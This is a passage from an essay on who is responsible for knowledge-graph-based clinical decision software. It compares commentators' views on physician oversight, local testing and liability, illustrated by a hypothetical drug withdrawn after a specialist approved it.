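Price describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's environment. A physician reading one X-ray would have had little chance of discovering this, which is why testing in several places matters. A graph used with little clinician oversight would also need targeted audits of contraindications, which random checks can miss.

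Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend a lasting role for physicians on different grounds. In their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They argue that treatment decisions have no single correct answer, because patients differ in their goals, circumstances and willingness to accept risk. A physician may have good reason to depart from a guideline and should answer for the result.

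This argument would hold even if every triple in a graph were correct. For example, one drug for a disease might be more effective while another has milder side effects. A graph can store those facts, but the choice depends on what the patient values. Price could accept this and still object to making physicians verify the facts. The two views conflict more directly over software that chooses treatments by itself, since Parsons and Rodman say accountability is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision.

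### Who would be liable for an outdated fact

Suppose a specialist correctly approves "drug A, treats, disease B" in January, and a regulator withdraws the drug in February because it damages the liver. In June the software still recommends it, a physician prescribes it, and the patient's liver fails. Liability for the patient's injury would depend on laws such as those on negligence and defective products, and possibly on the contract between the hospital and the developer. The US test and Article 14 don't settle it, because the US test determines whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, and Article 14 sets requirements for the software's design and use.

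The commentators' positions suggest different answers. They write about medical AI in general, so the last two columns of the table are partly inferred from their arguments.

| Position | Review of single suggestions | Review of the underlying knowledge | Responsibility for the outdated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro-Tobon and colleagues | Unreliable as a final safeguard | A task for developers | Mainly the developer |
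| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Largely symbolic | A task for institutions, with community oversight | The organisations that design and deploy the tool |
| Van de Sande and colleagues | Useful if the four conditions hold | Part of monitoring throughout the system's life | Unclear, but the hospital would have to provide the conditions |
| Price | Limited now, minimal later | Central and local testing, then random checks | Not primarily the physician |
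| Parsons and Rodman | Physicians keep treatment decisions | Outside their main argument | The physician for the decision, unclear for the fact |

The US exemption could weaken the physician's position. It applies only if the developer intends that professionals not rely primarily on the software, and a developer could cite that intention in its defence. The physician could reply that the tool displayed an expert's approval and did not show the withdrawal.

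Provenance would help a court or hospital decide between them. It could show that the specialist's approval was correct in January. It could also show when the developer learned of the withdrawal and whether the hospital had installed the latest version of the graph. If the developer had sent a correction in March and the hospital hadn't installed it, the hospital would bear more of the blame. If the screen had displayed a withdrawal notice, the physician would have more to explain.

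There is a practical case for making the graph's maintainer responsible for keeping its facts current. The maintainer can remove a withdrawn drug once for every user, whereas each physician would have to discover the error separately. Physicians would remain responsible for judging whether a treatment suits the patient. A hospital that edits its own copy of the graph would be responsible for those edits.
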